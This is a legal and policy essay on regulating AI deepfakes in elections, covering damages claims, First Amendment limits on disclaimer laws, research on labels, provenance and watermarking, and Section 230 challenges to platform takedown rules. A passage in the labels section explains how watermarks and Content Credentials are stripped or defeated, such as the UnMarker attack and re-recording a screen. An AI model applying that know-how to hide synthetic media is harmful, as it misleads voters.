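The **bribery recording** would meet every condition for a civil claim. The forger knows that the confession never happened, presents it as genuine and damages the candidate's reputation. But the law would not stop the recording from spreading before the vote, and the candidate might never find out who made it. Suppose the forger expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught and has only $50,000 to lose. Even a $500,000 award would then deter the forger no more than a guaranteed loss of $5,000. Investigators did catch Kramer, but he has refused to pay either the federal fine or the voters.

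The threat of damages should work better against campaigns and political committees, which can be identified and have money to pay. But most of the prominent 2026 ads would probably escape liability. For example, the committee that showed a synthetic James Talarico reading his real posts aloud could reply that the words were his own. Talarico would have to show that the fake performance hurt him in a way that the posts did not.

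The next case is a **realistic parody** in which the candidate's cloned voice boasts of taking bribes and the word "parody" appears only in the title. The satirist has not presented the recording as genuine, so a candidate who sues the satirist should lose, even if 20,000 of 400,000 viewers miss the title. Someone who knowingly removed the title and reposted the video as a leaked recording could be liable, but a viewer who believed the repost and shared it would not be. A satirist without much money may still fear the legal bills from being sued more than the verdict. A rule making the losing candidate pay those bills would help.

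The law's largest gap is the fake that helps a candidate. A supporter might forge a recording of the candidate angrily refusing a bribe. It might deceive as many voters as the forged confession, but the candidate is not injured and has no wish to sue. The opponent may have lost votes but has no claim, because he or she does not appear in the recording. If the supporter also forged the voice of a real businessman offering the bribe, he could sue, but only over the damage to his own reputation.

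This gap also revives Mendez's objection that one-sided laws are invalid even if they cover only unprotected speech. The state's best reply is that courts leave defamation unprotected because it injures people, so a law that requires injury does not favor some political opinions over others. That reply is stronger if the law covers everyone, not just politicians.

Another objection, based on Park's reasoning, is that defamation law may already cover most of these recordings. This is less of a problem for the model law than it was for Act 191, because a claim with the same limits as defamation restricts little additional speech. In practice, the model law would mainly help by settling that attributing false words to someone can count as defamation, and by letting victims recover the cost of a correction.

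The criminal ban on voting lies is more vulnerable. It does not require proof that anyone lost a vote, so a court that followed Stras would not treat it as a fraud law. Strict scrutiny would then apply again, and the state would have to show that election officials could not correct a false closing time before people relied on it.

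## Labels, disclaimers and records of origin

A label reaches people at the same time as the fake, while a fact-check arrives later. Suppose everyone who heard the invented bribery recording also saw a label that removed 60% of the recording's effect. On the earlier assumptions, the candidate would lose about 7,900 votes on the eve of the election, compared with 14,800 if a note appeared after 15 hours.

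A label could work as counter-speech that viewers see at the same time as the fake. But state disclaimer laws rely on the person who distributes the fake to attach the label. A forger will leave it off, and a satirist may object that the government is adding words to the joke.

### Words the speaker did not choose

The First Amendment protects decisions about what to leave out as well as what to say. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity. The figure was true and donors might have wanted it, but the Court held that forcing speakers to add a fact changes the content of their speech.

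The Montana Legislature used a similar idea to defend its deepfake law, whose preamble likens a deepfake to threatening someone into speaking or acting on camera. The candidate and the satirist can thus both complain that someone is putting words in their mouths. Only the satirist has a First Amendment claim, because the amendment restrains governments and the forger is a private person.

The preamble also says that a fabrication may leave a voter's opinion "irreparably tainted". But Montana allows the fabrication once the sponsor adds the state's disclaimer, which is an odd remedy if the damage can't be undone.

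### Campaign-finance disclosure or strict scrutiny

States want judges to treat AI labels like the statements that tell viewers who paid for a political ad. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld a federal disclaimer rule. The rule required certain television ads, including two ten-second ads in the case, to name whoever was responsible for them, both aloud and in text shown on screen for at least four seconds.

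The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which is lighter than strict scrutiny and requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court added that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive means. Under this test, a state could defend a law requiring AI labels without proving that fact-checks and denials would fail.

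The Campaign Legal Center (2025), a group that supports campaign regulation, argued in support of California that the public's interest in an informed vote justifies disclaimers on AI-generated election ads. The analogy to disclaimers about who paid for an ad has some force. "AI made this voice" and "this committee paid" are both checkable facts, and either may change how much weight a voter gives an ad.

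But an AI label describes the message itself, while a sponsor's name only identifies who is speaking. Some of the required wording goes further. Hawaii's disclaimer had to state that the depicted speech or conduct never occurred, which would make satirists reveal that their premise is invented.

Judge Mendez rejected the campaign-finance test in his 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He thought that satirists work in a creative setting unlike campaign finance, and that strict scrutiny would apply even without that difference. He cited *Riley*, *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) and *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

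*NIFLA* supports him less than he suggested. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court called the notice content-based, but it did not need to apply strict scrutiny because the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny.

*X Corp.* is much closer to what Mendez needed. California had ordered large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that even a pure "transparency" measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. That decision binds trial judges in California, Hawaii and Montana. Yet the same court had applied exacting scrutiny in 2023 to a San Francisco rule on naming donors in campaign ads, and upheld it. A state there would have to persuade the court that a label about how an ad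 was made belongs with the donor rule and not with the reports in *X Corp.*

### Labels that fill the screen

California's satire label had to state that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Its text had to be as large as the largest other text on screen, so a satirical video with a large title needed an equally large label.

For example, if the 12-character title "SMITH CHEATS" runs the full width of the screen in letters a sixth of its height, the label "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" takes six lines at the same size and covers the whole picture. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found in 2024 that the rule would do this to many videos, and Mendez repeated the point in 2025. He compared the label with a warning about sugary drinks that would have covered 20% of an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit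 had rejected that warning even under the lenient test for commercial disclosures, so a label this big would probably fail whichever test applied.

Size was only part of his objection. "Put simply," Mendez wrote, "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke."

Judge Park quoted that line in her order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. She held that Act 191's disclaimer requirement was content-based because it would alter the message and intended effect of the plaintiffs' speech. For example, one of Dawn O'Brien's images was to show Governor Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Act 191 would have required a label on that image, in letters at least as large as those on the sign.

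Act 191 also required anyone who edited an existing recording to cite the original. Readers could then compare the two, which makes a citation more useful as counter-speech than a warning alone. Park did not consider whether the citation rule could stand by itself. The rule would be hard to follow for an image generated from a written prompt, because such an image has no single original.

Both judges were thinking of people whose jokes work only when told deadpan. A campaign that shows its opponent in an invented scene doesn't have that reason to avoid a label, and a small line of text would do it little harm. But *X Corp.* applies whether or not the speaker is joking, so even a modest label requirement for serious ads may face strict scrutiny in the western states.

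Montana's rule tested part of that question, because it applied to political ads and the state wrote the disclaimer. In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), the challengers' lawyers object to "government-drafted disclaimers" and to the law's vagueness and viewpoint bias. Judge Watters held that the rule probably violates the First Amendment, MediaPost reported. She also found the law viewpoint-based, so the ruling does not settle whether a neutral label on paid ads would be constitutional.

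New Mexico's disclaimer law, HB 182, may provide a further test. In August 2026, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) asked a federal court to block the law on behalf of The Babylon Bee, which had posted a satirical travel advertisement for the state with about eleven seconds of AI-generated content. The Bee told the court that it would not label this video or any other.

Legislators who broaden a labelling requirement to fix one defect may create another. When Mendez refused to save California's satire-only label by shrinking it, he contrasted it with a rule "broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled". But *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, by the free speech group FIRE, criticises bills in Washington, Massachusetts, New York and Texas that would require disclosures on nearly all AI-generated media, arguing that they are not aimed at any specific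 problem. A label confined to realistic depictions of events that never happened would avoid both objections, though officials would then have to decide what counts as realistic.

### What viewers do with a label

The wording of a label affects what people learn from it. In *What Label Should Be Applied to Content Produced by Generative AI?*, Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which terms fitted various kinds of content. People connected "AI generated" with content made by AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

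A state should therefore word a label differently depending on whether it wants to tell voters that AI was used or warn them that the content is false. "AI generated" is easier to defend in court because it is a plain fact about production, but it is the weaker warning. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The AI label lowered both belief and willingness to share, but its effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

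The AI label also had this effect on true headlines and on human-written headlines. Participants tended to assume that AI had produced the whole article without supervision. Photographers complained of a similar misunderstanding in 2024, when Meta labeled real photographs "Made with AI" because the image files recorded the use of an editing tool. Meta then changed the label to "AI info".

Labels may do even less to make an argument less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Telling people that AI had written them made no significant difference, although almost everyone believed the label.

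That result is weaker evidence against deepfake labels than it looks, because an argument for a policy can be good whoever wrote it, while a recording of a confession is worthless as evidence if the confession never happened. Clark and Lewandowsky's work on deepfake warnings is a better guide to forged recordings. Many viewers still relied on the video after being warned, and an "AI generated" label in small type would probably do less than those warnings did.

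An AI disclaimer can also hurt an honest sponsor. In a 2024 New York University experiment with about 1,000 people, viewers thought worse of fictional candidates whose ads carried one. This reaction may discourage campaigns from deceiving voters, but it also penalises a campaign that used AI for a harmless background and gives sponsors a reason to omit the disclaimer where enforcement is weak.

### When the forger leaves the label off

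If most synthetic media carries labels, people may take a missing label as a sign that something is real. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) reported a closely related result in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one of their experiments, participants who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When the researchers marked some of the false headlines as false, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the marked ones and 36.2% of the unmarked false ones.

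Those warnings concerned accuracy and the headlines were text, so the effect of AI labels on video could be smaller. But it can be reasonable to infer that an unlabelled recording is more likely to be genuine. If 800 of 1,000 realistic political recordings are genuine and 200 are synthetic, a recording picked at random has an 80% chance of being genuine. If the makers of 150 synthetic recordings then obey a labelling law and the makers of the other 50 don't, 800 of the 850 unlabelled recordings are genuine, or 94%. A voter who hears the unlabelled bribery recording now has more reason to believe it than before the law passed.

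The effect depends on how well people obey the law and whether voters think others obey it. If voters learn that forgers routinely ignore the law, a missing label will reassure them less. Pennycook and colleagues also found that marking some true headlines as true removed the advantage of the unmarked false ones. The equivalent for recordings would be giving genuine footage a record of its origin.

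### How records of origin work

The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group of technology and media companies. Its system, called Content Credentials, works in four steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of what it did, such as when it made the file and which tool it used.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.
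3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key. A certificate links the key to a company or device.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If either fails, the file or its record has changed.

A valid record of origin shows who signed the file and what the signer claimed about it, but not whether the scene was real. For example, someone could play a deepfake on a television and film the screen with a camera that signs its footage, and the signature would be valid.

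The record is also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot or using a phone to record audio played through a speaker creates a new file without it, and many platforms remove such data when they process an upload. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave users any indication that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

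A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. The generator makes many tiny changes in a secret pattern, and a detector that has the pattern checks for it. In a simplified version, the generator moves each of 10,000 points in a recording up or down by 0.05 units, following a secret list. The detector flips the sign of each point listed as "down", then averages all the points. If ordinary variation at each point has a standard deviation of 1, an unmarked recording gives an average near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A marked recording gives about 0.05, five standard deviations higher, although no single change is noticeable.

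This watermark fails if someone keeps only 400 of the points, because chance variation in the average rises to 0.05 and the detector can no longer separate the mark from noise. Current systems use neural networks and survive much more editing, but a determined attacker can still defeat many of them. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) removed watermarks from AI images without knowing how the marks worked. After their attack, even the most resistant scheme they tested detected only 43% of its own images.

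An AI mark can also make real footage look fake. A politician filmed taking a bribe could run the footage through an AI tool that adds a watermark, then circulate the marked copy as proof of forgery. A journalist might use AI just to remove background noise, and the recording could end up with the same mark. Fact-checkers need to know what the tool changed, which a detailed signed record can show but a simple watermark may not.

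### California's and Europe's rules for toolmakers

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, regulates companies that make publicly available AI generators with more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio that names the company and the system and gives the time of creation. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. The companies must also give users a free detection tool and the option of adding a visible label.

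A 2025 amendment delayed these duties by seven months, and they took effect on August 2, 2026. Large platforms have duties from January 1, 2027, and camera and phone makers from January 1, 2028. A company can owe $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For obviously satirical, artistic or fictional work, they need only disclose this in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. A satirist could reasonably put the disclosure in the closing credits, which would address much of Mendez's complaint about the joke.

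Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market before that date until February 2, 2027 to start marking their output. Companies that breach the article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The disclosure duty does not cover people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so forgers acting alone might argue that they are exempt.

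Neither law would ensure that the bribery recording was marked. California's law does not cover small generators. The European rule has no size threshold, but a forger can download voice-cloning software and delete the code that adds the mark. In practice, the laws help against careless forgers who use a popular service and do not remove the mark.

### Three designs compared

American legislatures could require a visible label on all synthetic political media, require one only on paid ads, or require the makers of AI tools to add a hidden mark.

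| Design | Burden on speech | Likely test | Effect on a maker who means to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label on all synthetic political media | High: ordinary users and satirists must add the state's words | Strict scrutiny | Little, because an anonymous forger will omit it and may gain credibility |
| Visible label on paid ads | Moderate: falls on sponsors, and depends on size and wording | Exacting scrutiny at best; strict scrutiny is likely in western states | Some effect on named campaigns, none on anonymous posts |
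| Machine-readable mark added by the tool | Low for users; a technical duty for companies | Unsettled: the lenient commercial test, or strict scrutiny under *X Corp.* | Catches careless forgers, but others can remove or avoid it |

A universal labeling requirement is the worst of the three. It burdens the most speech, and the people most likely to obey it never meant to fool anyone. It would at least let prosecutors charge a forger for omitting the label without proving harm, but they would first have to identify the forger.

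Labels on paid ads are more promising because regulators can find the sponsor, and they would have suited many of the 2026 ads. A state law would have the best chance in court if it required a few neutral words, such as "This scene was created with AI", set a fixed minimum size for them, and covered flattering ads as well as attacks. It should also require the words to appear as soon as the synthetic scene does, unlike the delayed notice in Ken Paxton's ad. Even an immediate label would not answer the criticism in an ad like the one in which a synthetic James Talarico read out his real posts.

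A hidden mark burdens political speakers least because it changes nothing the audience sees or hears. A state could defend requiring one under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service if they are not unduly burdensome. Toolmakers could reply that a political video is not an advertisement for the tool that made it, and that *X Corp.* already rejected the state's appeal to transparency. They would have a stronger case if the mark identified the user, because *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) protected the right to hand out anonymous campaign leaflets. California's law mostly avoids this problem because it requires the mark to name the company and the system but not the user.

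Most voters will never check for the hidden mark, so it is better thought of as evidence that speeds up a correction than as a label. If the bribery forger used a popular generator and left the mark in place, a fact-checker might prove the forgery within minutes of getting the file. Under the earlier six-hour assumptions, issuing the correction after three hours instead of 15 would reduce the number of listeners who never hear it from about 230,500 to 82,000. If the fact-checker found no mark, the candidate would be no better off, because a genuine recording would have none either.

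Signed records of origin on genuine recordings could help more with official footage than with secret recordings. A campaign could sign its videos and a broadcaster its bulletins, so a fake like the one about Catherine Connolly would lack the expected signature. But viewers wouldn't expect a secret recording of a bribe to carry the candidate's signature. If every phone signed its recordings, an unsigned recording of a confession would look more suspicious, but a real whistleblower might remove the signature to avoid being traced.

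## Duties on platforms and public money for corrections

An anonymous forger can ignore a labeling law, but a large platform is easy to find and can stop showing a recording to new listeners. California tried to require platforms to do this in AB 2655, the companion to AB 2839. A state can also leave the recording up and pay for faster corrections, as Judges Mendez and Park both suggested.

### What AB 2655 required

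AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California, and its main duties began when a Californian reported a post. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) explains that the platform then had 36 hours to reply and describe any action it had taken. If it decided the post was a realistic fake likely to harm a candidate, it had to remove the post immediately, and no later than 72 hours after the report. Platforms also had to find and remove copies of fakes they had already taken down.

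The duty to remove fakes of candidates covered the 120 days before an election. For fakes posted outside that period, *California Statutes § 20514* (2024) required a label instead, starting six months before the election.

The deadlines were too slow for the invented bribery recording. Suppose a listener reports it at 9 a.m. on Monday, an hour after it appears. The platform would have until 9 p.m. on Tuesday, an hour after the polls close, to reply, and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to remove the recording. A cooperative platform could act much sooner, but it wouldn't need a law to do so.

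AB 2655 let candidates, election officials, the attorney general and local prosecutors ask a court to make a platform comply, according to the Governor of California (2024). But it gave nobody a way to sue over a wrongful removal. If a politician was filmed taking a bribe and reported the real footage as fake, a platform could delete it without breaking the law but might be sued for leaving it up.

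Platforms would also have struggled to judge the reports. According to a legislative analysis that X quotes, they would need to know who was running, when each election was and what each candidate had really said. X receives about 170 billion posts a year, and Mendez found that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections.

### Why Section 230 defeated it

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. California accepted that X and Rumble, a video platform, were online services and that their users supplied the fakes. The parties disputed whether AB 2655 treated the companies as publishers.

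Mendez ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025, that Section 230 barred the California law. He reasoned that deciding whether to take down a user's post is what a publisher does, and that adding a label is similar to editing because it changes how the post appears. The reporting duty depended on the other two, so it failed with them. It also conflicted with a separate clause of Section 230 that protects companies for giving users tools to restrict objectionable material. He said that "No parts of the statute are severable", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

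The ruling was no surprise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have made platforms block fakes from being posted. According to X, the committee expected a challenge under Section 230.

Mendez did not rule on the First Amendment question because Section 230 was enough to decide the case. The final judgment from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California protects only X and Rumble. But in the *Joint Stipulation Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California settled the remaining claims by Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. X reports that the state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service with Section 230 immunity, which covers practically every platform the law was meant for.

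California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial choice, so they do not act as publishers when they obey it. X replied that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's choice. The state also argued that platforms need not search for fakes and that any penalty would be for breaking state law, not for publishing. X answered that platforms must look for copies of them, and that every statute creates a duty to obey it, so California's exception would remove most of Section 230's immunity.

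Existing precedent favors X. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman sued Yahoo for failing to remove fake profiles of her after she reported them. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim, but it let her argue that Yahoo had broken a specific promise to remove the profiles.

Even if California won the appeal, it would still have to defend AB 2655 under the First Amendment. WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), a notice from a free-market legal group, argues that traditional free speech principles would defeat the law even without Section 230. AB 2655 exempts satire without defining it, but has the same one-sided test as AB 2839.

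In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against rulings that had denied it Section 230 immunity on some claims. A platform that loses the immunity argument early may therefore have to defend the whole case before it can appeal. The decision does not give states any new power to order removals.

### X's weaker position in Minnesota

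Minnesota's ban targets people who spread deepfakes, not platforms as such. X nevertheless argued that Section 230 overrides it, and the judge let that claim go ahead while putting X's constitutional claims on hold, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

Judge Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim on December 2, 2025, according to FindLaw. X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes with the intent the ban requires. Its lawyer admitted as much, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The judge noted that X described itself as playing a "backseat role" and leaving users to clarify deceptive posts through replies and Community Notes.

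X has since amended its complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has asked the judge to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution. The court has therefore not decided whether Section 230 overrides the ban. An intent requirement may help a state avoid that dispute, but only because it leaves most platforms free to host the fake.

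### A platform's own editorial choices

The Supreme Court considered platforms' First Amendment rights in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote posts, and Florida's restrictions covered posts by political candidates. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. A state may not override those choices to make the mix of opinions fairer.

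The reasoning also protects a platform that responds to a deepfake. X may attach a Community Note, and Facebook may remove the recording, even if a state objects. A state that orders a platform to remove the recording must respect the same editorial freedom and the rights of the user who posted it.

But in *Moody* the Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not compared all the laws' valid and invalid uses. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* that the Florida case was still going two years later, and that the trial judge had refused to decide it for either side without a trial.

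The decision also left open how far the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to what users do. In a later case about "addictive" feeds, the Ninth Circuit denied an industry group an injunction because the group had not shown how each company's feed worked and what it expressed, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*. This could weaken X's claim to editorial discretion in its Minnesota complaint, described in AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, because a company that says it leaves deepfakes to its users has less editorial judgment to point to.

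### Promises, archives and reports

States can still encourage platforms to make their own rules. Twenty technology companies, including X, Meta and Google, signed an accord in Munich in February 2024 on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work on detection and labels but did not commit to removing every fake. Platforms can also drop voluntary measures. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States.

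*Barnes* suggests one way to make such promises more reliable. If a platform told a candidate that it would review any reported fake within two hours, a court might hold it to that promise. But a cautious company would promise nothing to avoid that risk.

A public archive of political ads would help candidates find fakes aimed at small groups of voters. Meta and Google already run archives. Maryland required websites, including newspapers', to publish details of the political ads they carried, but in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) the Fourth Circuit held that the state could not apply that law to newspapers. The judges noted that Russian operatives in 2016 had relied mostly on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover. A rule limited to the largest ad sellers would have a better chance in court, though it would miss the bribery recording, which also spread in unpaid posts.

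States might also require platforms to report how long they take to answer complaints about fakes. In *Moody*, the Court indicated that a duty to explain individual removals is invalid if it unduly burdens expression, which is a lighter test than strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* makes it much harder to require platforms to report how they define disinformation. A report limited to response times would be easier to defend because it would reveal less about editorial policy.

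### An official reply service

The challengers in Hawaii proposed a government database or committee to track and flag fakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). An election office or an independent commission could run such a service.

Officials can respond quickly when they hold the evidence. On October 24, 2024, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. The county's Board of Elections declared the video fake the same day because the envelopes and other materials were not the county's. Federal agencies attributed the video to Russian operatives the next day.

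An election office would find the bribery recording much harder to rebut, because it knows what its envelopes look like but has no record of a candidate's private conversations. It would have to rely on the candidate's alibi or on an expert, as a newspaper would. An official service is therefore more useful against lies about voting than against forged scandals.

The staff need not cost much. Keeping two people on duty around the clock for the 60 days before an election, at $75 an hour each, would cost $216,000, plus the cost of forensic tests. A database would add little to that. Voters could use it to look up clips, and if it held digital fingerprints of confirmed fakes, platforms could use them to recognize copies, as they already do with terrorist videos.

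Getting the correction to voters is harder. Suppose the state texts all two million voters on Monday afternoon, at two cents a message ($40,000 in total), and 60% read the text before voting. Under the earlier assumptions about persuasion, the text would cut the candidate's loss from about 19,700 votes to 12,600.

But about 960,000 of the people who read the text would never have heard the recording. If just 1% of them decided not to vote for the candidate because of the text, the candidate would lose 9,600 votes, more than the 7,100 the text saved. The state would do better to answer the recording where it is spreading. A text correcting a false closing time doesn't carry this risk, because everyone who reads it learns when the polls really close.

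### Paying for fact-checks and teaching voters

A state could instead give money to newsrooms and nonprofit fact-checkers. Fact-checks often come out too late, so grants would help most if they paid for night and weekend shifts just before an election. Ten fact-checkers at $10,000 a month each would cost $200,000 for two months. An independent board could award the grants before the campaign starts, to keep politicians from rewarding friendly outlets.

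Schools, libraries and election offices could teach voters to judge what they see. This takes months but can begin long before any fake appears. The best evidence comes from written news. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, tested short tips of the kind Facebook had shown its users. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in a national American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians online. They did not help people in a largely rural part of northern India. In the United States, some of the benefit remained several weeks later.

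Tips such as checking the source help people judge headlines, but a leaked recording may have no source to check. That may explain why general warnings about deepfakes have worked so much less well than those tips. A court weighing a program that offers such tips or warnings should ask which skill it teaches and whether anyone has tested it on recordings.

Teaching voters the facts before a predictable lie appears is more promising. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), Carey, Fogarty and colleagues tested messages against claims of widespread voter fraud in the United States and Brazil. Both advance information about election security and corrections from credible sources increased confidence in elections. Election offices could use the same approach for lies that recur, such as false closing times or claims that people can vote by text. Adding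 a sentence to the notices they already mail would cost almost nothing. But they could not prepare voters for a particular forged confession, because they would not know its content in advance.

### When the government judges political truth

An official who declares a recording fake is judging political truth, even if nobody faces a penalty. The First Amendment does not stop a government from stating its own opinion, and whoever posted the recording remains free to reply. An official flag is therefore much less dangerous than a prosecution, but it can still hurt people who have done nothing wrong.

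In 2018 Brian Kemp was running for governor of Georgia while serving as secretary of state, the official in charge of elections. Two days before the vote, his office announced that it was investigating the state Democratic Party over an alleged attempt to hack the voter registration system. The state attorney general's office closed the case in 2020 after investigators found no evidence to support the allegation. Kemp's office had used official authority against his opponent's party when the party had hardly any time to answer, though it had punished nobody.

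Honest officials will make mistakes too. Suppose a committee reviews 80 genuine recordings and 20 fakes, and judges 95% of each group correctly. It flags 19 of the fakes and four of the genuine recordings as fake, so about one flag in six is wrong. Each of those four mistakes would help a politician escape a true accusation.

A committee with members from both parties would be harder to misuse but might say very little. Canada assigned five senior civil servants to warn the public about serious threats to a federal election, and they issued no warnings during the 2019 or 2021 campaigns. Their restraint protected voters from needless alarms, but a panel that speaks only in a national emergency would probably ignore a fake about one candidate for governor.

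A flag would be easier to trust if the committee published its evidence and admitted when it was unsure. It could report, for example, that the candidate was on live television at the time of the supposed conversation, and let voters draw the conclusion. Reporters could check that fact themselves.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials who flag a fake will also want platforms to see the flag. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court explained the limits on official pressure on private companies. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this would be unconstitutional coercion if true. Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade others not to support it, but they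 may not use government power to make a private company suppress it.

Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at an official's tone, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences and whether the company took the message as a threat. An election office could safely tell X that the candidate was on live television and ask it to consider adding a note. If the attorney general asked X to remove the recording by 6 p.m. and mentioned an open investigation into the company, a court would probably see a threat.

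*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, gives officials less reassurance than it seems to. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused particular removals or would probably cause more. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Someone whose post disappears shortly after a specific official request would have a much stronger case.

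Under AB 2655, a candidate or election official could report a post to a platform and then sue if the platform disagreed. In a reply service, the office that flags fakes should not also have the power to investigate, fine or sue platforms. It should publish every message it sends them, so that anyone whose post disappears can see what officials asked for.
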